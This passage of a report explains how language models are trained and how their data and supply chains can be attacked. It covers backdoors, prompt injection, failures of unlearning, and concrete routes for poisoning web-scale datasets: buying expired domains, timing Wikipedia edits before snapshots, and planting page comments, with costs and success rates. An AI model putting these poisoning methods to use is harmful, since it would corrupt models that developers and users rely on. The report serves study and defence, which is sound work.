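# Cyber risks of training and relying on AI models, from poisoned data to compromised model supply chains

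## How a model is made, and from whose data and parts

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program sets the weights by working through text, code, images or recorded actions (the training data) and adjusting the numbers until the outputs resemble the data. Whoever supplies the data therefore has some influence over how the model behaves, as does whoever supplies a ready-made model for others to build on. This means the system can be insecure even if the program that uses the weights has no flaws. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies write in *AI Data Security* (2025) that a model gets its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can alter the data can alter the logic.

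A hypothetical company sells home internet routers and wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. It trains the model further on its old support tickets and puts the result on its website. Many other people have already contributed to the assistant before the company starts work on it.

### Pretraining

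The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then checks which token really did come next. If the model gave that token probability p, the error, or loss, is −log p. This is close to zero when the model was confident and right, and large when it gave the true token little chance. Calculus yields the slope of the loss for each weight w, and the program moves every weight a small step against its slope:

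w ← w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

Here η sets the size of each step. Through these small steps, over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming habits and whatever else the text contains. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or whether it is true, so developers who want to keep something out of the model have to filter it from the text before training.

Most developers publish little about the text they use to train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for its Olmo 3 family of models along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public repository of copied web pages, made up 76.1% of it. Academic PDFs made up 13.6%, and program code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects, made up 6.89%. Wikipedia and its sister project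 Wikibooks made up only 0.04%.

The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion web documents. Rule-based filters removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages with odd lengths or heavy repetition, which together made up 84.6% of the pool. Deleting duplicates cut the remaining 39 billion or so to 9.7 billion. A small program then scored each page for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times each. People designed and tuned these steps, but nobody can read billions of pages, so the selection of individual pages is automated.

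A commercial model draws on a wider range of suppliers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training text for its model Claude Opus 5 exceeds 10 trillion tokens. Some of it came from Common Crawl, from datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face (a site where people share models and datasets), and from the company's own web crawler. Rightsholders licensed some, and other outside suppliers, whom Anthropic does not name, provided private datasets. Some came from physical texts, from Anthropic's employees, and from users who sent feedback or allowed the use of their chats. Other AI models generated part of the data, and some of those models never went on the market.

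Open projects also train on text from other models. Between pretraining and the later stages, the Olmo team ran a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, much of it mathematics, code and question-and-answer exercises that other models had produced. In principle, a fault in one model can pass to another through such text, even if the two share no weights.

Pretraining is also the stage that the router company is least able to do itself. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and 47 of those days went to pretraining and the two short stages that follow it. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at rental prices, excluding the research beforehand. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),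 a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

So the router company downloads a finished model, usually getting only its weights, the numbers that training produced, and not the training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fully open model with 16 billion weights, criticizes this practice because outside researchers cannot audit what may have contaminated the data when a laboratory releases only weights. The router company can't audit the data either, and it has less expertise than those researchers.

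### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If that text is a customer's question, the model may well produce more questions, since web pages often list questions together. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, makes the model answer the question instead. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good reply, and the program adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable, using the same kind of step as in pretraining. Hired writers and labellers have supplied much of this data, although developers increasingly use other models to generate it.

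The developer of the downloaded model has normally done one round of this already, and the router company adds another. It exports several years of tickets, treats each customer's message as the request and the support agent's answer as the reply, and trains the model on these pairs for perhaps a few hours. Training adjusts the weights so that the assistant uses the right product names and recommends the same fixes as the support staff. If an agent repeatedly gave bad advice, the training data includes that too. Customers wrote half of each exchange, even though the company thinks of the tickets as its own data.

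Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so each example has more influence on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with stronger models.

Reinforcement learning usually comes last. Here the program has no set reply to imitate. The model produces replies of its own, a scoring method rates them, and the program changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The data consists of the prompts and whatever lies behind the scores, and developers obtain the scores in several ways:

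- People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that second model then does the scoring. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses this older arrangement to illustrate the training pipeline in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.
- For mathematics and code, a program can check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.
- The Olmo and Instella teams both add a step, direct preference optimisation, that does without the scoring model. It takes pairs of better and worse replies and moves the weights towards the better one directly. Strictly speaking this is a form of fine-tuning, and both teams run it before reinforcement learning.

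Whoever writes the comparisons or tests therefore shapes the model without writing any text for it to imitate. For this reason, *Development-time threats*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, includes feedback datasets and reward functions (the scoring rules) among the items to keep under version control and restricted access.

The router company may never run full reinforcement learning, but it will probably put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and within months someone is likely to suggest retraining the model on the popular answers. If the company does, visitors to its website become suppliers of training data. The NSA and its partners recommend handling such feedback to the same security standard as the original training data.

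### The six parts of the supply chain

The company takes more than data and weights from others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries name six parts of the AI supply chain in guidance that the Centre updated in March 2026. Even a project as modest as this one has all six.

| Part | What it covers | At the router company |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training sets and knowledge bases, which organisations often keep for later retraining | The tickets and the customers' ratings, and behind them everything that went into the downloaded model |
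| Models | Trained weights and the files that package them | The open-weight model and the company's fine-tuned version of it |
| Software | Frameworks, libraries and other programs for building and running the system | The library that loads the weights, the training script, the chat window on the website |
| Infrastructure | The servers, storage and networks underneath | The machines that hold the tickets and serve the assistant |
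| Hardware | Graphics processors and other AI chips, with their drivers and firmware | The chips that do the fine-tuning and produce the answers |
| Third-party services | Outside providers, for anything from data hosting to running the whole system | The cloud host, the site that offers the model for download, a contractor who tidies the tickets |

Some of these parts pose newer problems than others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre finds that most infrastructure and hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems, though the drivers and firmware of AI chips add some exposure. Software risks are also mostly familiar, such as malicious packages with names similar to those of popular ones. A security team's existing habits help least with data and models.

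Each supplier also has suppliers. The router company depends on the model's developer, who depended on Common Crawl, which copied pages from millions of site owners. The company's contract, if it has one, covers only the developer. NIST observes that generative AI development is split among different organisations more often than the development of older predictive systems, and that a weakness in one widely used base model can reach many applications and their users.

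### Attacks on training and attacks on a running model

In this report, contaminated data means data containing material that harms the resulting model, whether or not anyone intended it to. (Machine-learning researchers often use "data contamination" more narrowly, for test questions that end up in the training data and inflate a model's scores.) Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data to change the resulting model. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present.

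A trigger can be a phrase or, for a model that reads images, a small patch of pixels. It works best when it is rare in normal use, because a common trigger would cause odd behaviour in everyday work and make someone suspicious. An attacker with access to the model's weights can instead change them directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. For the router company, this would mean that the file it downloaded had been tampered with before the company added any tickets.

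Unlike these attacks, which all change the model, prompt injection misleads it while it runs. An application such as the router assistant joins the company's instructions to text from elsewhere, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this, because the model only predicts the next token and has no internal boundary between instructions and data.

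Suppose a customer pastes a hidden command into the router company's chat window and gets the assistant to promise a refund. The command doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on the next customer's conversation. But if someone plants a hundred false tickets in the training data before the fine-tuning, their effect is stored in the weights and carries over to every copy. Deleting the tickets afterwards doesn't fix a model that has already trained on them. The company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version that it has reason to trust.

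Attacks on training and prompt injection overlap somewhat. Many assistants look up documents at run time and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the router company's assistant consults the product manuals this way, a false manual will steer its answers even though the model's weights haven't changed. OWASP argues that such a document store controls the model's behaviour as training data does, and needs the same protection. An injected command can also become training data if the company saves the chat containing it and later trains on it. From here on, this report covers attacks on training and on the resulting models, and discusses prompt injection only where it overlaps with them.

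### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort damage under three headings, and each has its own form in training.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Programmers normally test ordinary software on made-up records, but OWASP points out that training a model requires real ones. Real records are often sensitive. The router company's tickets, for example, contain names, addresses and occasionally a customer's password. A thief could copy the ticket file. The fine-tuned model might also repeat some of the file's contents to a stranger who asks in the right way, even after the company has deleted the file.

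Integrity means being unchanged since some reference point, which for the company could be the evening it exported the tickets. If a contractor with access edits forty replies overnight to tell customers to switch off the firewall, the file has lost its integrity, and a model trained on it may give the same advice. NIST also says an attack violates the integrity of a finished system when it makes the system misperform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants.

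Availability means that people can use a system when they need it. Attackers usually disrupt it by knocking servers offline, but poor training can also make a system unavailable. Someone who floods the support queue with nonsense tickets before the export could make the assistant so unreliable that the company has to take it down. Because the outage comes weeks after the attack on training, its cause is hard to find.

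For generative models, NIST adds a fourth heading, misuse, for attacks that remove the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's outputs. Further training can do this, so anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can try it. One technique may also fall under several headings. NIST lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy. A backdoor in the router company's model could compromise integrity by giving bad advice about firewalls, or privacy by revealing another customer's ticket.

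## What training adds to the risks of ordinary software

The argument that training creates a new kind of security problem has five premises:

1. Training data determines how a model behaves, so whoever can change the data can change the model's logic.
2. Much of the data comes from people the developer does not control.
3. Nobody can read the finished weights and review them as programmers review source code.
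4. Nobody can correct a learned flaw at one line, and the developer may have to train the model again.
5. Many products reuse one model and inherit its flaws.

All five are more or less true, but ordinary software has a version of each, so it isn't obvious how much risk training adds. Three cases are useful for checking this.

In early 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan hid code in XZ Utils, a library (ready-made code that other programs use) that most Linux systems include. The code would have let its author into other people's computers. By then Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than two years.

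In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a faulty list of virus signatures, the patterns its program uses to recognise malware. One pattern matched a harmless file that Windows XP needs to run. The program quarantined the file, and computers at many companies kept restarting.

The last case is hypothetical. Someone publishes a web page with false advice about securing home routers. Common Crawl copies the page, and the filters don't remove it. A developer then pretrains a language model on data that includes the page, and the page, perhaps along with others like it, shifts the model's answers.

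### Data that changes the logic

Engineers usually check code more carefully than data. Code determines what a program does, so a careful company has a second programmer check every change to it, while data is only the material the program works on. If a model takes its decision logic from data, as the NSA and its partners put it, this habit is unsafe for training. The router company would have to guard its old tickets as closely as its source code.

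Data has affected how programs behave for decades. McAfee's update changed a data file and no code, yet it caused a program meant to protect Windows to disable it. Configuration files control who can log in to a server, and a wrong entry there can be as bad as a wrong line of code. Security teams already guard the files that matter most.

Signatures and training examples take effect in different ways. Engineers wrote the rule for signatures, which is to compare files with the list and act on any match. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from a single entry which files it will match, and removing the entry removes its effect on future scans. Training has no such rule for individual examples. Each example changes the weights in a way that depends on their current values, and therefore on every earlier example. If the program trains on ticket A and then on ticket B, it calculates the update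 for B from weights that A has already changed, so nobody can tell from ticket B alone what it will do to the assistant.

A training example can also affect a model's behavior well beyond that example. In *Position*, a paper about terminology in this field, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) use "derived capability" for competence that a model gains from a set of data and applies outside it. Their examples include skill at mathematics, which a model can pick up from worked solutions, and a backdoor induced by a small number of poisoned samples. An entry in a signature list has no comparable effect, because the program applies it only as an engineer specified.

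### Suppliers the developer does not control

The NSA and its partners warn against assuming that a web-scale dataset is clean, and the same caution applies to software. The router company's website runs on open-source packages by hundreds of people the company has never met, and nobody there has read their code. Jia Tan's real identity is still unknown. Sherman (2025) draws the same parallel in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Companies already buy closed software from vendors who won't show the source code or list their own contractors, and they use open-source packages that an attacker may have taken over. They manage the risk with audits and monitoring, and Sherman thinks they can do some of the same for data.

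This objection is largely right, but training data still differs from software in how many people contribute and how their contributions are vetted. Jia Tan had to win over a human maintainer to get code into XZ Utils. The author of a web page needs nobody's approval, because a crawler collects the page and automated filters do the rest of the selection. A company can also list its software packages by name and version, which it can't do for the authors of billions of pages.

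Developers can train a model without depending on strangers. A factory that trains a fault detector on readings from its own sensors, for example, may have fewer outside suppliers of data than of software. Large language models depend on strangers because of the way developers build them.

### Reading source code and reading weights

Programmers review a change to source code by reading each line and checking what it does, but they would learn nothing about how Olmo 3 answers questions on firewalls from looking at any one of its billions of weights.

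The classic reply is forty years old. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves the source code spotless. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts from the compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions a machine runs. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so each new version has to go through the previous one. Thompson's attack uses this loop:

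1. The attacker adds a passage to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, it now inserts a secret password that opens any account.
2. Any reviewer of the compiler would notice that passage. So the attacker adds another, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both passages into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both passages from the source.

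From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, but the installed compiler puts the flaw back whenever somebody rebuilds either one. Thompson concluded that reviewing source code can't protect people who run code they did not wholly write themselves, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it.

Thompson wrote that the mechanism was as close to a learning program as anything he had seen. To teach the compiler a new character code, a programmer writes the code's number into the source once and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number with the character's symbol, because the installed compiler now contains the number. Like a trained model, the compiler contains information that nobody can find in its current source.

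The XZ case is a less ingenious example of a similar problem. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, an engineer who was not reviewing the library, discovered it while investigating why logins on his machine took about half a second too long.

Code review misses things, and software users rely on programs they can't fully check. But unlike a trained model's weights, every instruction in compiled code has an exact, documented meaning. Although reading the code is tedious, a specialist who suspects the login program can trace the instructions to the extra password. David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation sets out a systematic test for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the build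 process is repeatable and the second compiler isn't compromised in the same way, any difference needs an explanation.

Wheeler's test works because the source code determines the correct result, and a model has no equivalent. If an auditor had all of Olmo 3's training text and enough chips to reproduce its weights exactly, a perfect match would prove that the weights came from that text. It wouldn't show whether any of the text was poisoned, because the reproduced model would contain the poison's effects too.

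Weights can be partly inspected. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for signs of backdoors in a model's weights and responses, and tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Its researchers also found that language-model backdoors are "fuzzy", because an incomplete version of the trigger will often set them off, so a defender doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. Thompson's secret password, by contrast, must match exactly. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response, and a clean scan gives much less information than a line-by-line account of what the model will do.

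### Patching, retraining and unlearning

Once people know about a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually fix it quickly. Linux distributors responded to the XZ backdoor by returning to an earlier version of the library. McAfee replaced its faulty signature list the same day, although staff had to repair many of the damaged computers by hand.

The software industry also has shared systems for describing flaws: CVE, a catalogue of known flaws; CWE, a list of the types of weakness behind them; and CVSS, a scale of severity. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2026 paper, finds no widely accepted comparable standard for AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, found that 82% of the vendors had no policy specific to AI. Most seem to assume that their existing policies are enough. The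 study raises the question of how a data scientist is supposed to "patch" a model by retraining it.

Retraining a large model without the false page about routers would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for a cheaper way, machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Yoon and colleagues set out the definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and R everything else. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield slightly different models, and the definition compares whole distributions of models, written 𝓛. An unlearning method that turns the trained model into a new model Θ′ is exact if

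𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R)

where Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R alone. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some small tolerance τ.

Yoon and colleagues complain that many methods sold as unlearning don't aim at this. Instead, they train the model to refuse certain questions, make certain answers less likely, or put a filter in front of the model. These measures may be enough for a product, but a little more fine-tuning, or just storing the weights at lower precision, can bring "forgotten" material back. Even if the router company's assistant has stopped giving the bad advice in tests, it may still give it when a customer words the question differently.

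Poisoned data is a hard test of unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tried eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They made the task easier in one respect by giving each method all the poisoned examples. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. None matched retraining across the attacks.

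In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 cut a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed when the poison was meant to make the model get particular inputs wrong.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean examples do, so a small amount of computation can't move them back. They also move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the direction clean examples move them, so more training on clean data doesn't reverse the change.

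In practice, a developer would rarely have the complete set of poisoned examples. When a program crashes, an engineer can usually trace the crash to the line responsible. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues tried to trace a model's bad output to the training examples behind it, and found that even the most advanced technique did not do so reliably.

Retraining from scratch, an expensive option, can also fail when the developer has found only part of the manipulated data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, 2024) reports that with 1% of the training set manipulated, retraining left the harm in place even when the developer had found and removed 80% of the bad examples. An unlearning method that weakens the weights most important to the identified examples did better, removing one common type of backdoor when the developer had found only a tenth of the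 manipulated examples.

More recent work is more encouraging. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in six language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor made the model either switch language, write in capitals or recite a fixed sentence. The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Removing one backdoor often suppressed others that nobody had targeted. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, for example, removing the switch to German also disabled the switch to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect.

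Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could deliberately plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing any unknown ones left by an attacker. This repair would take little effort, but so far it is unreliable. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other types, and an attacker would presumably choose whatever survives best. Training a model to ignore a trigger may also leave the backdoor in place. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes experiments on image classifiers in which researchers found substitute triggers for a backdoor, trained the model to ignore them, and then measured the attack success rate again. It stayed above 95% for three types of attack on one standard set of images.

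Small code changes fix most software flaws, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Some flaws in ordinary software can't be fixed either, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of several generations of iPhone. Apple had put that code in read-only memory, so no update can correct it in the phones already sold.

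The difficulty of the repair also depends on when the bad data entered training. If the false replies were among the router company's tickets, the company would need another few hours of fine-tuning, which is about as inconvenient as a large software update. If the false advice entered during pretraining, the company could only switch models, filter the answers, or wait for the model's developer to act.

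### One model in many products

A flaw in a popular library spreads to many products, just as a flaw in a base model does. In late 2021, companies around the world had to search for products affected by a flaw in Log4j, a small Java logging library.

When Log4j's developers issue a fix, a company that uses the software replaces the old version with the corrected one and keeps most of its own code unchanged. The router company's fine-tuning, however, changed the weights of the particular model it downloaded. If the developer releases a corrected model, the company has to fine-tune that one from the beginning and test the result again. Software companies have the same problem with programs they have copied and heavily modified, but with fine-tuned models it is normal.

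### How far existing security practice reaches

Sherman warns against "AI exceptionalism" that treats all AI data as new and ignores decades of work on protecting data. The brief lists seven data components in the AI supply chain: training data, testing data, models, their architectures (the layout by which data flows through a model), their weights, and two kinds of connecting software through which other programs use a model. It gives a company three ways to choose protections for any of these components: by whether the data is in storage, on the move or in use; by who might attack and what they are capable of; or by who its suppliers are and how secure they are.

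Published controls already cover much of this. NIST's standard control for stored information calls for encryption, offline storage and protected hardware for the encryption keys, all of which work for model weights as well as for payroll records. Sherman imagines a university worried about its health data, where the likely thief is good at breaking in through routers and phones but can't break encryption. The university should therefore encrypt the data and keep it offline where possible. The router company could protect its tickets the same way.

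Sherman finds that such measures don't adequately cover at least two risks, data poisoning and backdoors in neural networks. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or by altering the model's architecture. An integrity check on a scraped page will reveal any change made after the company collected it, but the page may already have been poisoned by then. Encrypting the page doesn't remove the poisoned content. Sherman therefore recommends filtering training data, testing how models behave, and asking suppliers to attest to what they have done about both risks.

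This division seems right, although poisoning falls on both sides of it. Access controls stop an intruder from editing the ticket file after the export, but they fail when harmful content arrives through the normal channel, and then somebody has to judge the content itself. Sherman's three recommendations concern prevention and oversight, not the repair of a model that has already learned something harmful. The experiments on unlearning suggest that ordinary practice helps least with that repair.

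### Differences in kind and differences in degree

The three cases come out differently on each premise.

| Premise | Hidden code in XZ | McAfee's signature list | Poisoned web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data changes the logic | Only in part: the attacker hid code in data files, but it ran as code | Yes, by a rule that engineers wrote | Yes, but nobody wrote a rule for what the page would do |
| Outsiders supply it | Yes, after winning a maintainer's trust | No, the vendor wrote it | Yes, with only automated filters in the way |
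| Nobody can review it | Reviewers could have read the code, but missed it | Reviewers could have checked the entry | Reviewers can read the page, but not its effect on the weights |
| Repair is hard | Users went back to an earlier version | The vendor replaced the list the same day | The developer retrains, goes back to an older model or tries unlearning |
| Many products inherit it | Yes | Yes, among the vendor's customers | Yes, and each fine-tuned copy needs its own repair |

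AI models and ordinary software both rely on outside suppliers and shared components, and the risks from these differ only in degree. Training on web text involves far more strangers than any software project does, and fine-tuned copies of a model are harder to update than libraries, but a security team would recognise both problems. Data can also change how ordinary software behaves, as it did for McAfee's customers.

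Nobody specifies how a given piece of training data will change a model, so reviewing its weights differs in kind from reviewing code, even code with a backdoor as well hidden as Thompson's. The weights have no fixed meanings, as a compiled program's instructions do, and no source code that specifies what they should do.

Repairing a model differs from repairing ordinary software partly in degree and partly in kind. The time it takes is a matter of degree, from a few hours for the router company's tickets to months for a large base model. The difference in kind is that a maintainer who deletes a malicious line of code knows it is gone, while a developer who has retrained a model or used unlearning can only test whether the behaviour comes back. Better tools for reading weights might one day let developers confirm that it is gone.

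## How outsiders' content reaches a training set

The false page about home routers got into the training data because the example said so. In practice, three conditions have to hold before an outsider's text can affect a model. Someone has to place the text where a developer might find it. The developer, or a supplier such as Common Crawl, has to collect it. Then it has to stay in the data through filtering. The chance that one attempt succeeds is therefore a product, in which the bar means "given that":

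P(included) = P(placed) × P(collected | placed) × P(kept | collected)

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that hundreds of papers started from this assumption and asked whether an attacker could do so in practice. They found two ways, split-view poisoning and frontrunning. Much of the difficulty is knowing in advance what a developer will collect, and both methods get around it.

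### Split-view poisoning: web addresses that change owners

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million pictures, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the pictures themselves, so anyone training on the dataset downloads them from the original sites. This may happen years after the publisher compiled the list, and by then an address may lead to a different picture. Attacks that exploit this are called split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different versions of the same dataset.

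If the owner of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone can register the name and put any picture at the address listed in the dataset. People who download the dataset afterwards get the new picture with the old caption. Because the list of addresses is public, the attacker doesn't have to guess what a crawler will visit.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets and checked the price of the expired ones. In each dataset, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year or less. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, or 0.61% of those in FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M was already vulnerable at release because it took nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains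 collected early on had expired by then.

The team then bought six domains from each dataset to see whether anyone was still downloading the pictures. They logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but they answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false picture. To test the effect on a model, they replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, using only addresses that $1,000 would have bought, and trained an image model on it. With 1,000 replaced pictures for each target, the model gave the chosen image the attacker's label for six targets out of ten.

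An attacker using this route controls the picture but not the caption or the list, which the publisher controls. Whoever downloads the pictures decides whether to check that they are still the originals. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the datasets added hashes, digital fingerprints that allow this check, but three large datasets released later had none. The route doesn't work against collections that store the content itself, as Common Crawl does.

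### Frontrunning: edits just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia. It forbids crawlers on the live site, so developers use the complete snapshots it publishes, which start on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a training set. But a false edit that is online when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later.

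When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots, the snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, taking nearly a day. They could use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could still fail by editing after the program had passed, or so early that a volunteer undid the change first. Without making any edits themselves, the team estimated both risks from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history, in which about a third of the reversals they could identify took more than an hour.

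An attacker with the best timing could have got false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions have shorter and more regular snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. These figures don't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person can edit or its bans on abusive accounts. Carlini and colleagues thought these defenses would probably keep a real attacker well below the estimates.

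Volunteers may remove an attacker's edit within minutes, but Wikipedia's operators decide when snapshots are taken. The team therefore suggested that the operators take articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until volunteers had reviewed recent edits. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia's operators acknowledged the problem, but in May 2025 the NSA and its partners still said the snapshots were taken at known times.

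How much Wikipedia matters as a source of training text depends on the model. It supplied more than three quarters of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but makes up a tiny part of Olmo 3's training data. Datasets in languages other than English tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can't take over the millions of ordinary web pages that supply most pretraining text, but many of those pages let visitors add their own content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on a random page would end up in a training set.

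They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for comment systems. Posting false comments on real sites could have harmed people, so they simulated it by replacing existing comments in the stored copies of the pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through a text-extraction program and then through the filters that the Olmo team had published with its data. As a separate check, they posted comments to copies of WordPress, a common program for running websites, on their own machines and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted text.

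| Condition | Share that met it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% of pages | The site's owner |
| The comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% of injected comments | The crawl's operator and the model's developer |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% of those | The model's developer |

The 5.5% is itself a product. General rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Over the whole chain,

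0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo data. That comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, which nobody could do.

An attacker could more realistically aim for 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in one well-known experiment. To get that many into the final data, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Only 3.4% of those pages would have a comment system, so the attacker would need to post roughly 6,300 comments, which one person could do with automated posting software.

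The first figure in the chain is probably too high, though. Some comment systems aren't open to strangers, and the simulation couldn't show how many comments a spam filter or moderator would have stopped. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comment systems, but only 84,429 of them, or 23%, accept comments without an account. This sample differs in size from the main one, so the share is only a rough guide. If the attacker could use only those pages, the chance per random page would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. An attacker could do better by choosing pages carefully than by picking them at random.

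A comment's wording seems to matter less than the page it is on. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with injected ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate didn't rise significantly. The filters judge whole pages, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the article above it.

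Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote poisoned pages, a plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in about 1%. Rephrasing would therefore hinder many backdoors, including some of the kind behind the 250-document figure, but leave most ordinary falsehoods in place.

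#### Why advertisements failed

Advertising also puts an outsider's words on thousands of other people's sites, without the owners approving each advertisement. But Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertising network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

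The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. About 5.6% did contain readable text, but no advertiser wrote it. The text was either topic links that Google generates for unsold slots or stray program code. So an advertiser can control what human visitors see on a page without influencing the text that a developer collects from it.

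#### The effect on models

Poisoned data helps an attacker only if the model learns from it. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on the web part of the Olmo data, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The poison consisted of short exchanges that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The team gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which rival they favoured, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, on data without poison.

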